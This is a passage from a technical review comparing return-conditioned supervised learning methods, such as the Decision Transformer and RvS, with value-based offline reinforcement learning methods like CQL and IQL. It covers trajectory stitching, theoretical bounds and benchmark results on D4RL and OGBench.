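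*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the same datasets. Both models again performed poorly, especially in the smallest and largest ball mazes.

### From goals to returns

The definition extends to returns if $g$ is a return-to-go. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' three-state problem, no training run from $s_0$ returned 1, but a policy cloned from all the runs gets a return of 1 from there a third of the time. Because the state $s_0$ and the return 1 each occur in training but never together, they form a test pair.

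Returns, unlike goals, can require the model to handle a new number and a new combination at once. A goal is a state that some run visited, so the model has already received it as an input, but a stitched return can be a number that no run earned, such as 8 on the warehouse robot's log.

In the return-conditioned task in Ghugare and colleagues' paper, a simulated agent with a first-person view has to collect two keys, worth 1 point each, and go back to where it started. Each of the two recorded policies collects only one key, a different one in each case, so every successful run returns 1. The model is then tested with a target return of 2. If it fails, the task can't show whether the cause was the unseen combination or the unseen return.

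Goal-conditioned models also learn more from poor runs than return-conditioned models do. From a run that ends in the wrong corner of a maze, a goal-conditioned model can still learn how to reach that corner, while a return-conditioned model learns only how to get a return of 0.

Lei and colleagues compile D4RL results for six AntMaze datasets. The return-conditioned Decision Transformer scored 64.5 and 60.5 on the two datasets from the smallest maze and less than 1 on each of the other four. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method, scored between 53 and 84 on all six. Unseen start–goal combinations may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, because most start–goal pairs in these mazes already occur in the data.

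Negative results for goal-conditioned models are a bad sign for return-conditioned models, which receive less information and may also be given returns unlike those in their training data. Positive results carry over less reliably, because a user can specify the place a robot should reach but has to guess the best return to command.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The theorems about return conditioning suggest that stitching has to come from the training objective, usually through a Bellman backup. A second account is that stitching might come from a network's ability to generalize.

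These accounts lead to different predictions about training. If stitching depends on the objective, a method that learns each label from a single run should fail no matter how large its network is, and adding a backup should fix the failure. If generalization can produce stitching, a larger network or a better internal representation might be enough without a backup. A backup could also fail if the network generalizes badly.

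Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) argue that, outside small problems, even a backup needs generalization. In their comparison, an ant crawling on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in an empty room almost never does. When recorded paths don't share states, a backup can pass value between them only if the network assigns similar values to similar states.

### Moving boxes on a grid

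*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* tests the predictions in a simple grid world, where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions. It compares two ways of learning the value of an action for a given goal. *Temporal difference* (TD) methods use a backup, while *Monte Carlo* methods learn from what followed in the same run, which is also where RCSL gets its labels.

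The paper tests both versions of deep Q-networks (DQN) and C-learning. It also tests contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), a Monte Carlo method that learns to match each state and action with states reached later in the same run.

In the *Quarters* task, the agent learns to move all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one. In the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by making two of the moves it learned in training. With one box on a 6×6 board, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing, while CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN had much success, but with four boxes its test success rate was zero.

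The failures occurred because an agent would sometimes carry one box directly towards the final quarter while the others were still in the first or middle quarter. This produced arrangements it had never seen in training, where the learned values were unreliable. A backup clearly helped in this task, but it did not guarantee stitching.

In the *Few-to-Many* task, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. The agent therefore has to move more boxes than any training task required. It can solve the test without visiting unfamiliar arrangements of boxes, so only the combination of arrangement and goal is new.

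The Monte Carlo methods did much better here. When training required moving two of three boxes, every method except Monte Carlo DQN lost only a little performance on the test, and TD DQN lost almost none. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute Monte Carlo DQN's poor result to weak exploration. CRL also performed well when training required moving three of four boxes.

Larger networks reduced the loss for both kinds of method. The small network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning gained the most. The paper concludes that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. But the size comparison covered only Few-to-Many, so it does not show that a larger Monte Carlo network could solve Quarters, where the backup had made the most difference.

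Changing the network's structure did not help. A *quasimetric* network estimates distances that obey the triangle inequality, so the distance to a goal is never more than the distance through an intermediate point. The quasimetric method did worse than CRL, even though this property might seem ideal for joining paths. A possible reason is that every move in the grid is equally easy to reverse, so being able to represent one-way distances was no advantage.

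These results are evidence against the claim that stitching requires a backup, but they are weaker evidence about return-conditioned models. All five methods estimate the value of each action and favor the actions with the highest estimates. RCSL instead reproduces how often each action occurred with a given return. The agents also collected 500 million steps of their own experience, which an offline learner cannot do.

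That experience may have made the test easier than it looks. The methods treat states that a run happened to reach as goals, even if the run failed at its assigned task. If an inexperienced agent moved a box off its target, this relabeling could produce a training example in which all three boxes moved, which would make the test combinations less new than the task design implies.

### Longer tasks from offline data

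Offline tests avoid this problem because the log is fixed. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) used OGBench, a newer benchmark. The runs provided in its stitching mazes span at most four cells, and the test goals are farther away.

Goal-conditioned cloning reached 45 percent of the test goals with a four-legged robot in a medium maze, but only 3 percent in a large one. It averaged 26 percent over eight tasks, while three value-based methods averaged 8, 14 and 16 percent. A suitable objective therefore did not guarantee a good result.

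The researchers then added a second training loss, which made the clone's network predict its own representation of later states in the same run. This was meant to make the representation of a distant goal similar to those of the places on the way to it, so that the policy would set off in the right direction. The average rose to 35 percent. This supports the generalization account, since the added loss used no backup and never compared states from different runs. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned the weight of the loss for each environment and reported the best result. Success also fell once goals were more than four cells away, and no method reached the most distant goals in the benchmark's giant maze.

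*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why such representations could help. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a policy trained on nearby goals will also succeed at distant ones if it is *invariant to planning*, meaning that it takes the same action whether the command is the final goal or a waypoint on the way. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary cloning produces such a policy.

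Training on more distant goals from the same runs is not an easy solution, because it can make policies worse at reaching nearby goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found this effect in cloned policies and, to a lesser extent, in reinforcement learning policies. The paper suggests that the cause may be that a distant goal reveals less about which action the agent should take now.

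In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two accounts. They kept the goal-conditioned clone the same and changed only where its training goals came from. In three of the four versions, a generative model supplied half the goals by predicting states that might follow each recorded action. The numbers below are success rates, in percent, for a simulated point in four OGBench mazes. The teleport maze sends the agent to a random exit when it enters certain cells.

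| Source of training goals | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Model trained on single runs | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
| Model trained with a one-step backup | 96 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Model trained with recorded futures and a longer backup | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |

The backup here predicts future states instead of rewards. To predict where a run might lead, the model uses its own prediction from a later state, and that prediction may draw on other runs that pass through the same area. The best version starts from a recorded state several steps ahead, so it relies less on its own predictions. It also predicted further ahead than the other two models, which performed worse when the researchers extended their range.

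The increase from 37 to 79 percent is strong evidence for the objective account, because goals that crossed between runs added a lot, while goals from single runs added little. But the one-step backup still failed completely in the giant maze, and IQL, which backs up values, averaged only 35 percent across the four mazes. CRL, the Monte Carlo method that had done well at moving boxes, averaged 4 percent.

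The same pattern appeared when a simulated robot arm had to move several cubes or press several buttons. The clone succeeded in 44 percent of tests after training on long, varied recordings, but in only 13 percent when each recording showed a single action, such as moving one cube. Adding goals from the best model raised this to 52 percent.

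## Where return conditioning matches value-based learning

A Bellman backup can combine pieces of different recordings, but the guarantees for value-based learning rest on conditions that RCSL does not need. RCSL has conditions of its own. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the two, using the best bound they knew of for a pessimistic value-based algorithm:

| Condition | Value-based learning | RCSL |
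|---|---|---|
| Environment | May be random | Must be nearly deterministic |
| Commanded return | Not needed | The user must know a good one |
| Coverage | The best policy's individual steps | Whole runs that earned the commanded return |
| Network | Must represent the values and every backup of them | Must represent the policy |

### Covering steps or covering runs

The value-based bound assumes that the best policy visits each state-action pair at most $C$ times as often as the behavior policy does. Under this assumption, the good steps can all come from different runs.

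Suppose a task has 20 steps. At each step, one action earns a point, the other earns nothing, and both lead to the next step. A policy that chooses at random takes each good action half the time, so $C = 2$ regardless of the task's length. But it earns all 20 points only about once in a million runs, and the RCSL bound depends on that frequency.

Neither approach's error clearly shrinks faster with more data. The value-based error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ for $N$ trajectories, but only in a version of the algorithm that nobody can run efficiently. The practical version's error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with 16 times for RCSL. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say it is unclear whether either analysis gives the best possible rate.

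### Bellman completeness

A value-based learner starts from a guess at the values and applies backups until they converge. When a network stores the values, it must be able to represent the final ones (*realizability*) and the result of every backup along the way (*Bellman completeness*). Enlarging the network does not ensure Bellman completeness, because it must also represent the backup of each new function it can represent. If either condition fails, the bound gains an error term that more data cannot reduce.

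Zhou and colleagues prove that this can make a large difference. Their Theorem 1 constructs a series of deterministic problems with about $3u$ states each, where $u$ sets the size, and data that contain every action in every state. A return-conditioned network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons can represent the best policy at every size. A Q-network, which outputs the value of each action, needs at least $(u-2)/2$ neurons in its hidden layer to satisfy both conditions, so its width has to grow linearly with the number of states.

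The reason is visible in a small case. For $u = 4$, these are the rewards and optimal values of one action in four of the states, before scaling:

| State | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 7.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Optimal value | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

From states 5 and 7, the action leads to a state where another half point is available. This puts the values on a straight line, and two neurons are enough to represent the optimal values of both actions throughout the problem. But if the network starts with a value of 0 everywhere, the first backup gives only the rewards, which form a zigzag with $u-2$ bends. Each neuron can account for at most two of these bends. RCSL never has to represent this intermediate function.

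However, the theorem provides little evidence about the benefit of conditioning on returns. Three-quarters of the runs in its data follow the best policy throughout, and each of the others departs from it in a single state. In the smallest problem that Zhou and colleagues simulated, with $u = 16$, the best action outnumbers the alternative by more than 150 to 1 in every state where the choice matters. A clone that always took the most common action would also be optimal. Zhou and colleagues note that RCSL succeeds here because the data contain expert runs.

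Their simulations do not isolate the effect of width either. The return-conditioned network reached the optimum at all ten sizes, from $u = 16$ to $u = 160$, and Q-learning never did. But Q-learning also failed with $4u$ neurons, more than eight times the theorem's minimum, so a shortage of neurons is not enough to explain the result. In 47 of the 50 simulations, Q-learning finished only 1 point below the optimum, and the optimum ranged from 66 points in the smallest problem to 642 in the largest.

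RCSL's lead over CQL was much larger in a 2023 maze experiment with expert runs in the data. As Zhou and colleagues varied the network's width from 64 to 1,024 neurons, RCSL averaged between 90 and 113 points and CQL between 12 and 38. Neither method's average matched the best recorded run, which earned 137.9. Zhou and colleagues attribute CQL's failure to a lack of Bellman completeness, but they did not measure completeness, and CQL is difficult to tune. Emmons and colleagues averaged 11.4 in their own CQL runs on AntMaze, compared with the published average of 50.6.

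### Point masses, mazes and a pen

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested return-conditioned models on a point-mass task with three reward functions. The recorded steps were the same in all three versions, but the models did worse as high returns became rarer. This helps to separate the effect of which steps the data covers from the effect of how often it contains high returns.

The value-based method IQL outperformed these models even with the gradual reward, where return coverage was best. TD3+BC was less reliable. The walks left parts of the plane unvisited, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that such gaps can make training unstable for simple value-based methods.

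They then tested the same methods on D4RL. The value-based methods scored highest on most datasets, by the widest margin on AntMaze, where the behavior policy was highly random and good performance required stitching. The larger mazes were the hardest for RCSL. The AntMaze scores that Lei and colleagues compiled in 2025 show the same pattern.

The exception was a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. Its *human* dataset has only 25 trajectories, of good but not optimal quality, with rewards throughout. TD3+BC was highly unstable on this dataset. IQL did about as well as the return-conditioned models overall, but the Decision Transformer beat it, perhaps because the transformer could use the history. With 5,000 expert trajectories, the value-based methods recovered. Brandfonbrener and colleagues credit the larger dataset's wider coverage, but its trajectories were also of higher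 quality, so we can't tell which change mattered.

### How the gap changes with data quality

In 2021, Emmons and colleagues compared RvS with several other methods and concluded that it was competitive with the best of them. They based that conclusion on two versions of RvS together, one conditioned on returns and one on goals. The table gives average D4RL scores for the return-conditioned version. The filtered clone imitated the top 10 percent of runs, except in AntMaze, where it imitated every successful run. Where CQL has two scores, the first is from Emmons and colleagues' own experiments and the second is the published score.

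| Data | Clone | Filtered clone | RvS | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Locomotion, medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.0 | 100.8 | 99.1 |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 | 19.8 | 11.4 / 50.6 |
| Kitchen | 51.5 | 36.7 | 1.0 | not tested | 18.9 / 48.2 |

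On locomotion tasks, the return-conditioned models matched CQL only when half the data came from an expert, and on that data the filtered clone slightly outperformed them all. On medium-replay data, CQL scored 15 points higher than the better return-conditioned model.

In Kitchen, RvS conditioned on returns almost never succeeded, although plain cloning did well. Filtering also failed on one Kitchen dataset, where every recorded run completed the chores in order. Cloning scored 65.0 when trained on all the data but 4.0 when trained on only the top tenth, presumably because little data was left.

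The goal-conditioned version of RvS scored 53.5 on AntMaze and 54.0 on Kitchen, which accounts for the paper's favorable conclusion. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalize. The goal-conditioned version requires knowing how the reward is defined, whereas a return-conditioned model needs only the recorded rewards.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, help to explain why good data narrow the gap. They consider tasks whose total return is at most 1, such as those that end in success or failure. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the loss relative to the best policy by

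$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}, \qquad \text{value-based: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the horizon, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $C$ is the coverage ratio defined above. If the best policy produced the data, $C = 1$ and the first cloning term disappears. Otherwise, that term remains no matter how much data the learner has.

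For example, with 50 states, a horizon of 20 and a million recorded steps, the bounds at $C = 1$ are 0.001 for cloning and about 0.03 for the value-based method. At $C = 1.05$, the cloning bound rises to about 0.5, half of the highest possible return, while the value-based bound hardly changes. The two bounds cross at a $C$ of about 1.003. They are upper limits on the loss, so the crossing point does not show where one method overtakes the other.

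Kumar and colleagues also prove that when $C = 1$, no offline method can improve on cloning by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. All the loss then comes from states missing from the data, where any method's choice of action is a guess. Value-based learning can still gain from expert data if the environment has helpful structure, such as few *critical* states, where it matters that the agent takes the same action as the expert. A wide corridor has few critical states because many steering choices are equally good.

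With noisy data, the theory favors value-based learning on long tasks. In experiments on grid worlds, robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, Kumar and colleagues found that carefully tuned value-based methods could beat cloning, including versions that used the rewards. These versions are closer to RCSL than plain cloning is, but the bounds above cover only plain cloning.

In 2023, *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* compared CQL and the Decision Transformer on different shares of the best and worst locomotion runs. CQL reached its highest score with about the top 5 percent of runs, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20 percent. Adding lower-return runs to the medium-replay data sometimes made CQL worse, but it never hurt the transformer. When the researchers started from the worst runs instead, the transformer learned about a third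 faster than CQL on medium-replay and at a similar rate on medium-expert.

This stability is a practical advantage of the return input, since the model can learn that a run is poor without copying it. But CQL still scored higher with the full datasets and original rewards, by about 13 points on medium-replay and by less than 4 on the other two, close to the pattern Emmons and colleagues found.

### When the reward comes only at the end

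The same 2023 study found a much larger difference when the reward came only at the end of a run. It used D4RL locomotion and Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks. The Robomimic data here came from controllers at various stages of training. Scores are D4RL points and percentages of successful attempts:

| Data and rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, rewards throughout | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
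| D4RL, total moved to the last step | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, rewards throughout | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, reward only at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

Moving the rewards to the end of each trajectory halved the D4RL score of CQL, a value-based method, although the states and actions stayed the same. A value-based learner has to pass the final reward back through every earlier step, while return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) labels each step with the return.

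The change also created a problem that ordinary sparse rewards do not have. The final reward now depended on the whole run, which the last state does not reveal. A backup assumes that the current state and action determine the expected reward, and the researchers acknowledge that their change may break this assumption. On Robomimic, where the data included both kinds of reward, CQL lost only about 5 points with sparse rewards. It was already far behind with rewards throughout the run, so sparse rewards cannot be the main reason it failed there.

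This makes the result easier to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues, who list sparse rewards among the conditions that favor value-based learning over cloning. In their analysis, a sparse reward limits how much a single mistake can reduce the return, and the state still contains the information needed for a backup. IQL does well on AntMaze, which also rewards the agent only at the goal.

In 2025, Omori and colleagues found that a filtered clone, which imitates only the good runs, did slightly better than the Decision Transformer on both D4RL and Robomimic when rewards came only at the end. On Robomimic, the clone succeeded in 89 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for the transformer and 30 percent for CQL, a value-based method. The transformer's lead over value-based learning in these tests therefore does not depend on return conditioning, since the clone did at least as well without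 it.

The newer study adds little independent evidence about value-based learning. Its D4RL averages for CQL are identical to those from 2023, and it did not test IQL, which was more stable in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments. Omori and colleagues rely on earlier work to argue that the Decision Transformer is not the better choice for tasks with rewards throughout the run, but the results of that work are mixed (see the Robomimic scores above).

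The OGBench results described earlier show that value-based methods can have difficulty with stitching in practice. They do not show that a return-conditioned model would do better, because the models were given goals instead of returns.

### Human demonstrations and noise

Plain cloning can beat both approaches when the data comes from people. In the 2023 study, on Robomimic demonstrations from a single skilled operator, cloning succeeded 91 percent of the time, the Decision Transformer 83 percent and CQL 46 percent. With data from the least skilled operators, the rates were 60, 52 and 6 percent. Cloning had the highest success rate on all eight combinations of operators.

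The return input was of little use in these tasks because each demonstration ended with the same fixed reward. A clumsy run and a smooth one could have the same return, and the better runs differed mainly in being shorter. The transformer also received only one time step, so it could not use the history. The researchers suggest that the datasets were good enough for imitation but too small for a transformer.

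Adding an equal amount of random behavior changed the ranking. Cloning's performance dropped most, while the Decision Transformer and CQL lost less than 10 percent on average. CQL's results varied widely, though. It lost nearly all its performance on skilled demonstrations of lifting a cube and nearly doubled its score on a task of placing a can.

The study trained the models on deterministic D4RL tasks and added random noise to their actions only during evaluation. With moderate noise and medium-expert training data, all three methods deteriorated by similar amounts. With stronger noise and medium-replay data, CQL deteriorated least. The training runs contained no such noise, so none of their high returns were due to it. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy copes with disturbances. The gambling and 2048 tests described earlier provide stronger evidence about lucky returns.

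The table below lists the approach that the evidence favors for each property of the data or environment.

| Property | Favored approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many expert runs, predictable results | About equal; filtered cloning also does well | Medium-expert scores from Emmons and colleagues, 2021 |
| Varied, mediocre runs with rewards throughout | Value-based | CQL's lead on medium-replay in 2021 and 2023 |
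| Good steps recorded, but good whole runs rare or absent | Value-based, if training is stable | Point-mass and AntMaze tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022; AntMaze scores compiled in 2025 |
| Returns that depend heavily on chance | Value-based | Proofs and small examples; gambling and 2048 tests, 2022 |
| Best achievable return unknown | Value-based | Conditions of the theorems; RCSL experiments usually tune the command |
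| Values much harder to represent than the policy | RCSL or cloning | Theorem 1 of Zhou and colleagues, for a constructed problem with expert data |
| Total reward moved to the last step | RCSL over CQL; filtered cloning at least as good | D4RL tests, 2023; Omori and colleagues, 2025 |
| Few human demonstrations, rewards throughout | RCSL over TD3+BC; close to IQL | Pen task with 25 trajectories, 2022 |
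| Human demonstrations with the same final reward | Plain cloning | Robomimic tests in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, 2023 |

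## Training methods that add stitching

Return-conditioned training misses good combinations of different runs because each return label comes from a single run. Designers have tried to fix this by changing the labels or commands, the history the model sees, the training loss, or the data. The S–M–N–T log is a useful check on these methods because the best recorded run from S earns 6, going through N, while the best stitched policy earns 14, going through M.

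### Relabeling steps with learned values

The most direct fix is to replace the return labels. The Q-learning Decision Transformer (Yamagata et al., 2023) trains a value-based learner on the log, relabels the recorded steps using the learned values, and then trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. In the example, a backup gives M a value of 10, so the move from S to M is labeled 4 + 10 = 14 instead of 4. The data at S now includes a command of 14, so the model can reach the best stitched policy.

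Relabeling works only if the values are right, because an error in a value becomes an error in a training label and no later step corrects it. The published results are mixed. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on six D4RL locomotion datasets that average 53.6 for the relabeled model and 61.7 for the plain Decision Transformer. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports results in Maze2D, a set of D4RL mazes for a simulated point, where relabeling raised the score from 18.1 to 57.3 in the smallest maze but lowered it from 31.7 to 13.3 in the medium one. However, *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists only 8.2 for the plain transformer in the medium maze, and compared with that score, the relabeled model's 13.3 would be a gain.

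### Predicting the highest recorded return

Reinformer, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, avoids a value backup. It trains one transformer to predict both the highest return-to-go that the data support from the current situation and the action that goes with it. When the model acts, it follows this loop:

1. Predict the highest return-to-go from the current state and recent history.
2. Use that prediction as the command and output an action.
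3. Carry out the action, observe the next state and predict again.

The user supplies no return, and the loop ignores the rewards received along the way.

Ordinary regression would predict the average return from a state. *Expectile regression* moves the prediction towards the top of the range by penalizing underestimates more than overestimates. For a recorded return $g$ and a prediction $\hat g$, the loss is

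$$\big|\,m - \mathbf{1}[g < \hat g]\,\big|\,(g - \hat g)^2.$$

An underestimate has weight $m$ and an overestimate has weight $1-m$. At $m = 0.5$ the weights are equal and the prediction is the mean. At $m = 0.99$ an underestimate adds 99 times as much to the loss as an overestimate of the same size.

Suppose the returns recorded from a state are all either 0 or 10, and a share $p$ of them are 10. The prediction that minimizes the loss is then

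$$\hat g = \frac{10\,m\,p}{m\,p + (1-m)(1-p)}.$$

| Share of runs that returned 10 | $m=0.5$ | $m=0.9$ | $m=0.99$ | $m=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

Zhuang and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the highest recorded return as $m$ approaches 1 and never exceeds it. Their conclusion that the command stays inside the data doesn't follow, because a prediction of 5 is below the maximum but matches no recorded return. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* makes this objection and proposes *quantile regression*, which uses the absolute error instead of the squared error. In cases like this one, quantile regression with a high enough setting selects exactly the highest recorded return.

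Neither version reaches 14 in the example, because the highest-return trajectory recorded from S still goes to N. Conditioning on history can also prevent stitching. Reinformer's theorem strictly concerns the highest return that followed the same recent history. In the three-state problem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a model that relied on the full history would predict 0 at $s_2$ and miss the good action.

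In the 2024 experiments, Reinformer averaged 78.7 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL. Its lead was larger in Maze2D, where it averaged 63.4, compared with 28.5 for the Decision Transformer and 46.2 for the value-based method IQL. But on the two medium AntMaze datasets it scored 13.2 and 10.6, far below IQL.

Part of the improvement came from repeatedly predicting the command. Zhuang and colleagues compared this with giving the same trained model the highest return in the dataset as its starting command. Predicting the command improved AntMaze scores by about 19 percent in the small maze and 70 percent in the medium one. Raising $m$ helped up to a point, but performance could fall at 0.999. On HalfCheetah, that setting produced overestimates that did not fall to zero by the end of the run, although they did no visible harm.

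### The Reinforced RCSL theorem

Reinforced RCSL, presented at NeurIPS 2025, turns the same idea into a theorem. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* defines the best achievable in-data return $f^\star(s,h)$ as the highest return-to-go of any trajectory that the behavior policy could produce through state $s$ at step $h$. The policy conditioned on this return is $\pi^\star_\beta$. Theorem 4.1 compares it with ordinary RCSL, whose command falls by the reward received at each step:

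$$J(\pi^\star_\beta) \ge J(\pi_f) \quad \text{for every such command } f \text{ covered by the data}.$$

The proof assumes deterministic transitions. As with the walks on a graph, the model departs from the best recorded run only for one that is at least as good. The paper describes the method as strictly better than RCSL, but the theorem allows a tie, and the two methods tie at 6 on the S–M–N–T log.

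Learning this policy from a finite log requires assumptions similar to those for ordinary RCSL, but return coverage now means that the highest return must occur with probability at least $\tilde c$ from every state where the method sets a command. This is a strong requirement because the highest return is often the rarest. Suppose there are 10 states and 10 steps, the rarest state occurs in 1 percent of runs, and its highest return follows in 1 percent of those visits. The theorem then requires about 76,000 runs for 95 percent confidence that the log contains every state's highest return.

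Resetting the command to the highest recorded return at every step also repeatedly favors lucky runs. According to the paper, the method's target policy can be arbitrarily far from optimal in a random environment.

A second theorem reaches the best stitched policy in deterministic problems by relabeling the log several times. Pass $k$ works backwards through each run and sets

$$\tilde g^{\,k}_h = \max\big\{\,r_h + f^\star_{k-1}(s_{h+1}),\;\; r_h + \tilde g^{\,k}_{h+1}\big\},$$

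where $f^\star_{k-1}$ is the highest label left by the previous pass. Each pass allows for one more switch between runs, and $H-1$ passes are enough for a problem with $H$ steps. The S–M–N–T problem needs only one pass, which changes the label on the move from S to M from 4 to 14.

The paper distinguishes this procedure from dynamic programming because each pass uses a return found by the previous pass, whereas the Bellman equation uses the optimal value. This distinction is weak, since value-based learning also starts from rough value estimates. The claim that the method stitches without dynamic programming is convincing for the single-step version, but not for the version that reaches the best stitched policy.

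The paper's experiments use the single-step version. In a point-mass maze where 10 percent of the runs reached the goal, the model stitched with a regression setting of 0.95 but not with 0.85. When only 1 percent of the runs reached the goal, stitching required 0.99. As in the table above, rarer successes required a higher setting.

On nine locomotion datasets, RvS averaged 58.2 with the best single rule for setting the command. The quantile version of Reinforced RCSL raised this to 66.9. But RvS averaged 65.2 with the best of the three tested commands for each dataset, so the main benefit was that the user no longer had to tune the command. The one large exception was HalfCheetah medium-replay, where the score rose from 15.2 to 38.7. With a transformer, the method improved the locomotion average by less than two points.

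The limit is clearer in AntMaze. On one medium dataset, the Decision Transformer scored 0, the single-step method about 3, and a hybrid that added a learned value function about 50.

### Dropping part of the history

Wu and colleagues' Elastic Decision Transformer (2023) addresses the case where a model has started badly and conditioning on its history leads it to continue performing poorly. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the model uses expectile regression to estimate the highest return-to-go for several history lengths, then chooses its action using the length with the highest estimate. It therefore uses a longer history when a run is going well and a shorter one when it is going poorly.

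In the three-state problem, the full history at $s_2$ predicts a return of 0, but the current state alone predicts 1, so the method would drop the history and take the good action. At $s_0$, however, the recorded returns give it no basis for preferring the move to $s_2$. Shortening the history also doesn't change the choice at S in the S–M–N–T example, because the history there is already empty. The method uses no value backup or dynamics model, and only adds a comparison of recorded returns at a state that several runs share.

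The results fit this narrow role. The Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 76.4 on locomotion, less than two points above the original Decision Transformer, and the two scored almost the same in Maze2D. In Zhuang and colleagues' reproduction, the Elastic Decision Transformer scored 0 on both medium AntMaze datasets.

### Conditioning on a learned value

A label can also pool what happened after similar steps in many runs, as Lei and colleagues proposed in 2025. Their method trains a generative model to predict which states tend to follow each state and action, and uses it to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. The policy trains with this probability as an extra input. The method also uses expectile regression to estimate the highest such probability available in each state, and gives the policy that estimate as its command. Lei and colleagues also extended the method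 to tasks with returns.

Lei and colleagues developed the idea in QHyer, which drops the return-to-go. They argue that returns carry little information when a reward comes only at the goal, because every step of a failed run has the same label. In a medium AntMaze dataset, returns could distinguish better steps from worse ones for only 25 percent of state-action pairs, compared with 92 percent for the learned value.

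However, neither method uses a backup, so it is unclear how they connect separate runs. The 2025 paper illustrates stitching with two runs that cross at $s_2$: $s_0 \to s_2 \to s_3$ and $s_1 \to s_2 \to g$. It gives the move from $s_0$ to $s_2$ a one-half chance of reaching the goal $g$, which is correct for a clone that chooses its next move based only on being at $s_2$. But the value model trains on what followed in the same run, and no run from $s_0$ reached $g$, so its estimate would be zero. The method can stitch these runs only if the network generalizes from $s_1$ to $s_0$. QHyer's theorems do not remove this limit, since they define the target value as the best outcome in any single run and cover only deterministic transitions.

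The expectile step looks for the highest values, so it can select overestimates. Both papers found that performance fell when the expectile was set too close to 1. QHyer uses a *normalizing flow*, a generative model that computes probabilities exactly, because the earlier method's estimates were only lower bounds. QHyer still identifies this value model as the main source of error on tasks with camera images and noisy behavior.

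### Adding a value term to the loss

Q-Aided Conditional Supervised Learning (QCS), the method of Kim and colleagues, keeps the original returns as labels and changes the loss. It first trains a value function $Q$ with IQL and then freezes it. For each step of a trajectory $\tau$ with total return $R(\tau)$, the policy minimizes

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\big(R^* - R(\tau)\big)\,Q(s, \hat a),$$

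where $a$ is the recorded action, $\hat a$ is the model's action and $R^*$ is the best return for the task or in the dataset. The first term rewards imitation, and the second rewards actions with high learned values. On the best runs the second term disappears and the model simply imitates. On poor runs the value function has more influence.

In the S–M–N–T example, the correct values are 14 for moving to M and 6 for moving to N. Both runs from S have returns below the maximum, so their value terms push the model towards M. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this push outweighs the imitation term, and the model can reach the best stitched policy. The model can also choose actions that nobody recorded, which could bring it closer to the true optimum or make it pick bad actions that the value function overrates.

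Kim and colleagues designed the weighting around one such error. They trained a policy only to maximize $Q$ and compared it with the Decision Transformer. On medium-replay data, the value-maximizing policy scored higher on all three simulated bodies, for example 91.2 to 66.6 on Walker. On expert data, it scored between −4.1 and 1.8, while the transformer scored above 90 on every body.

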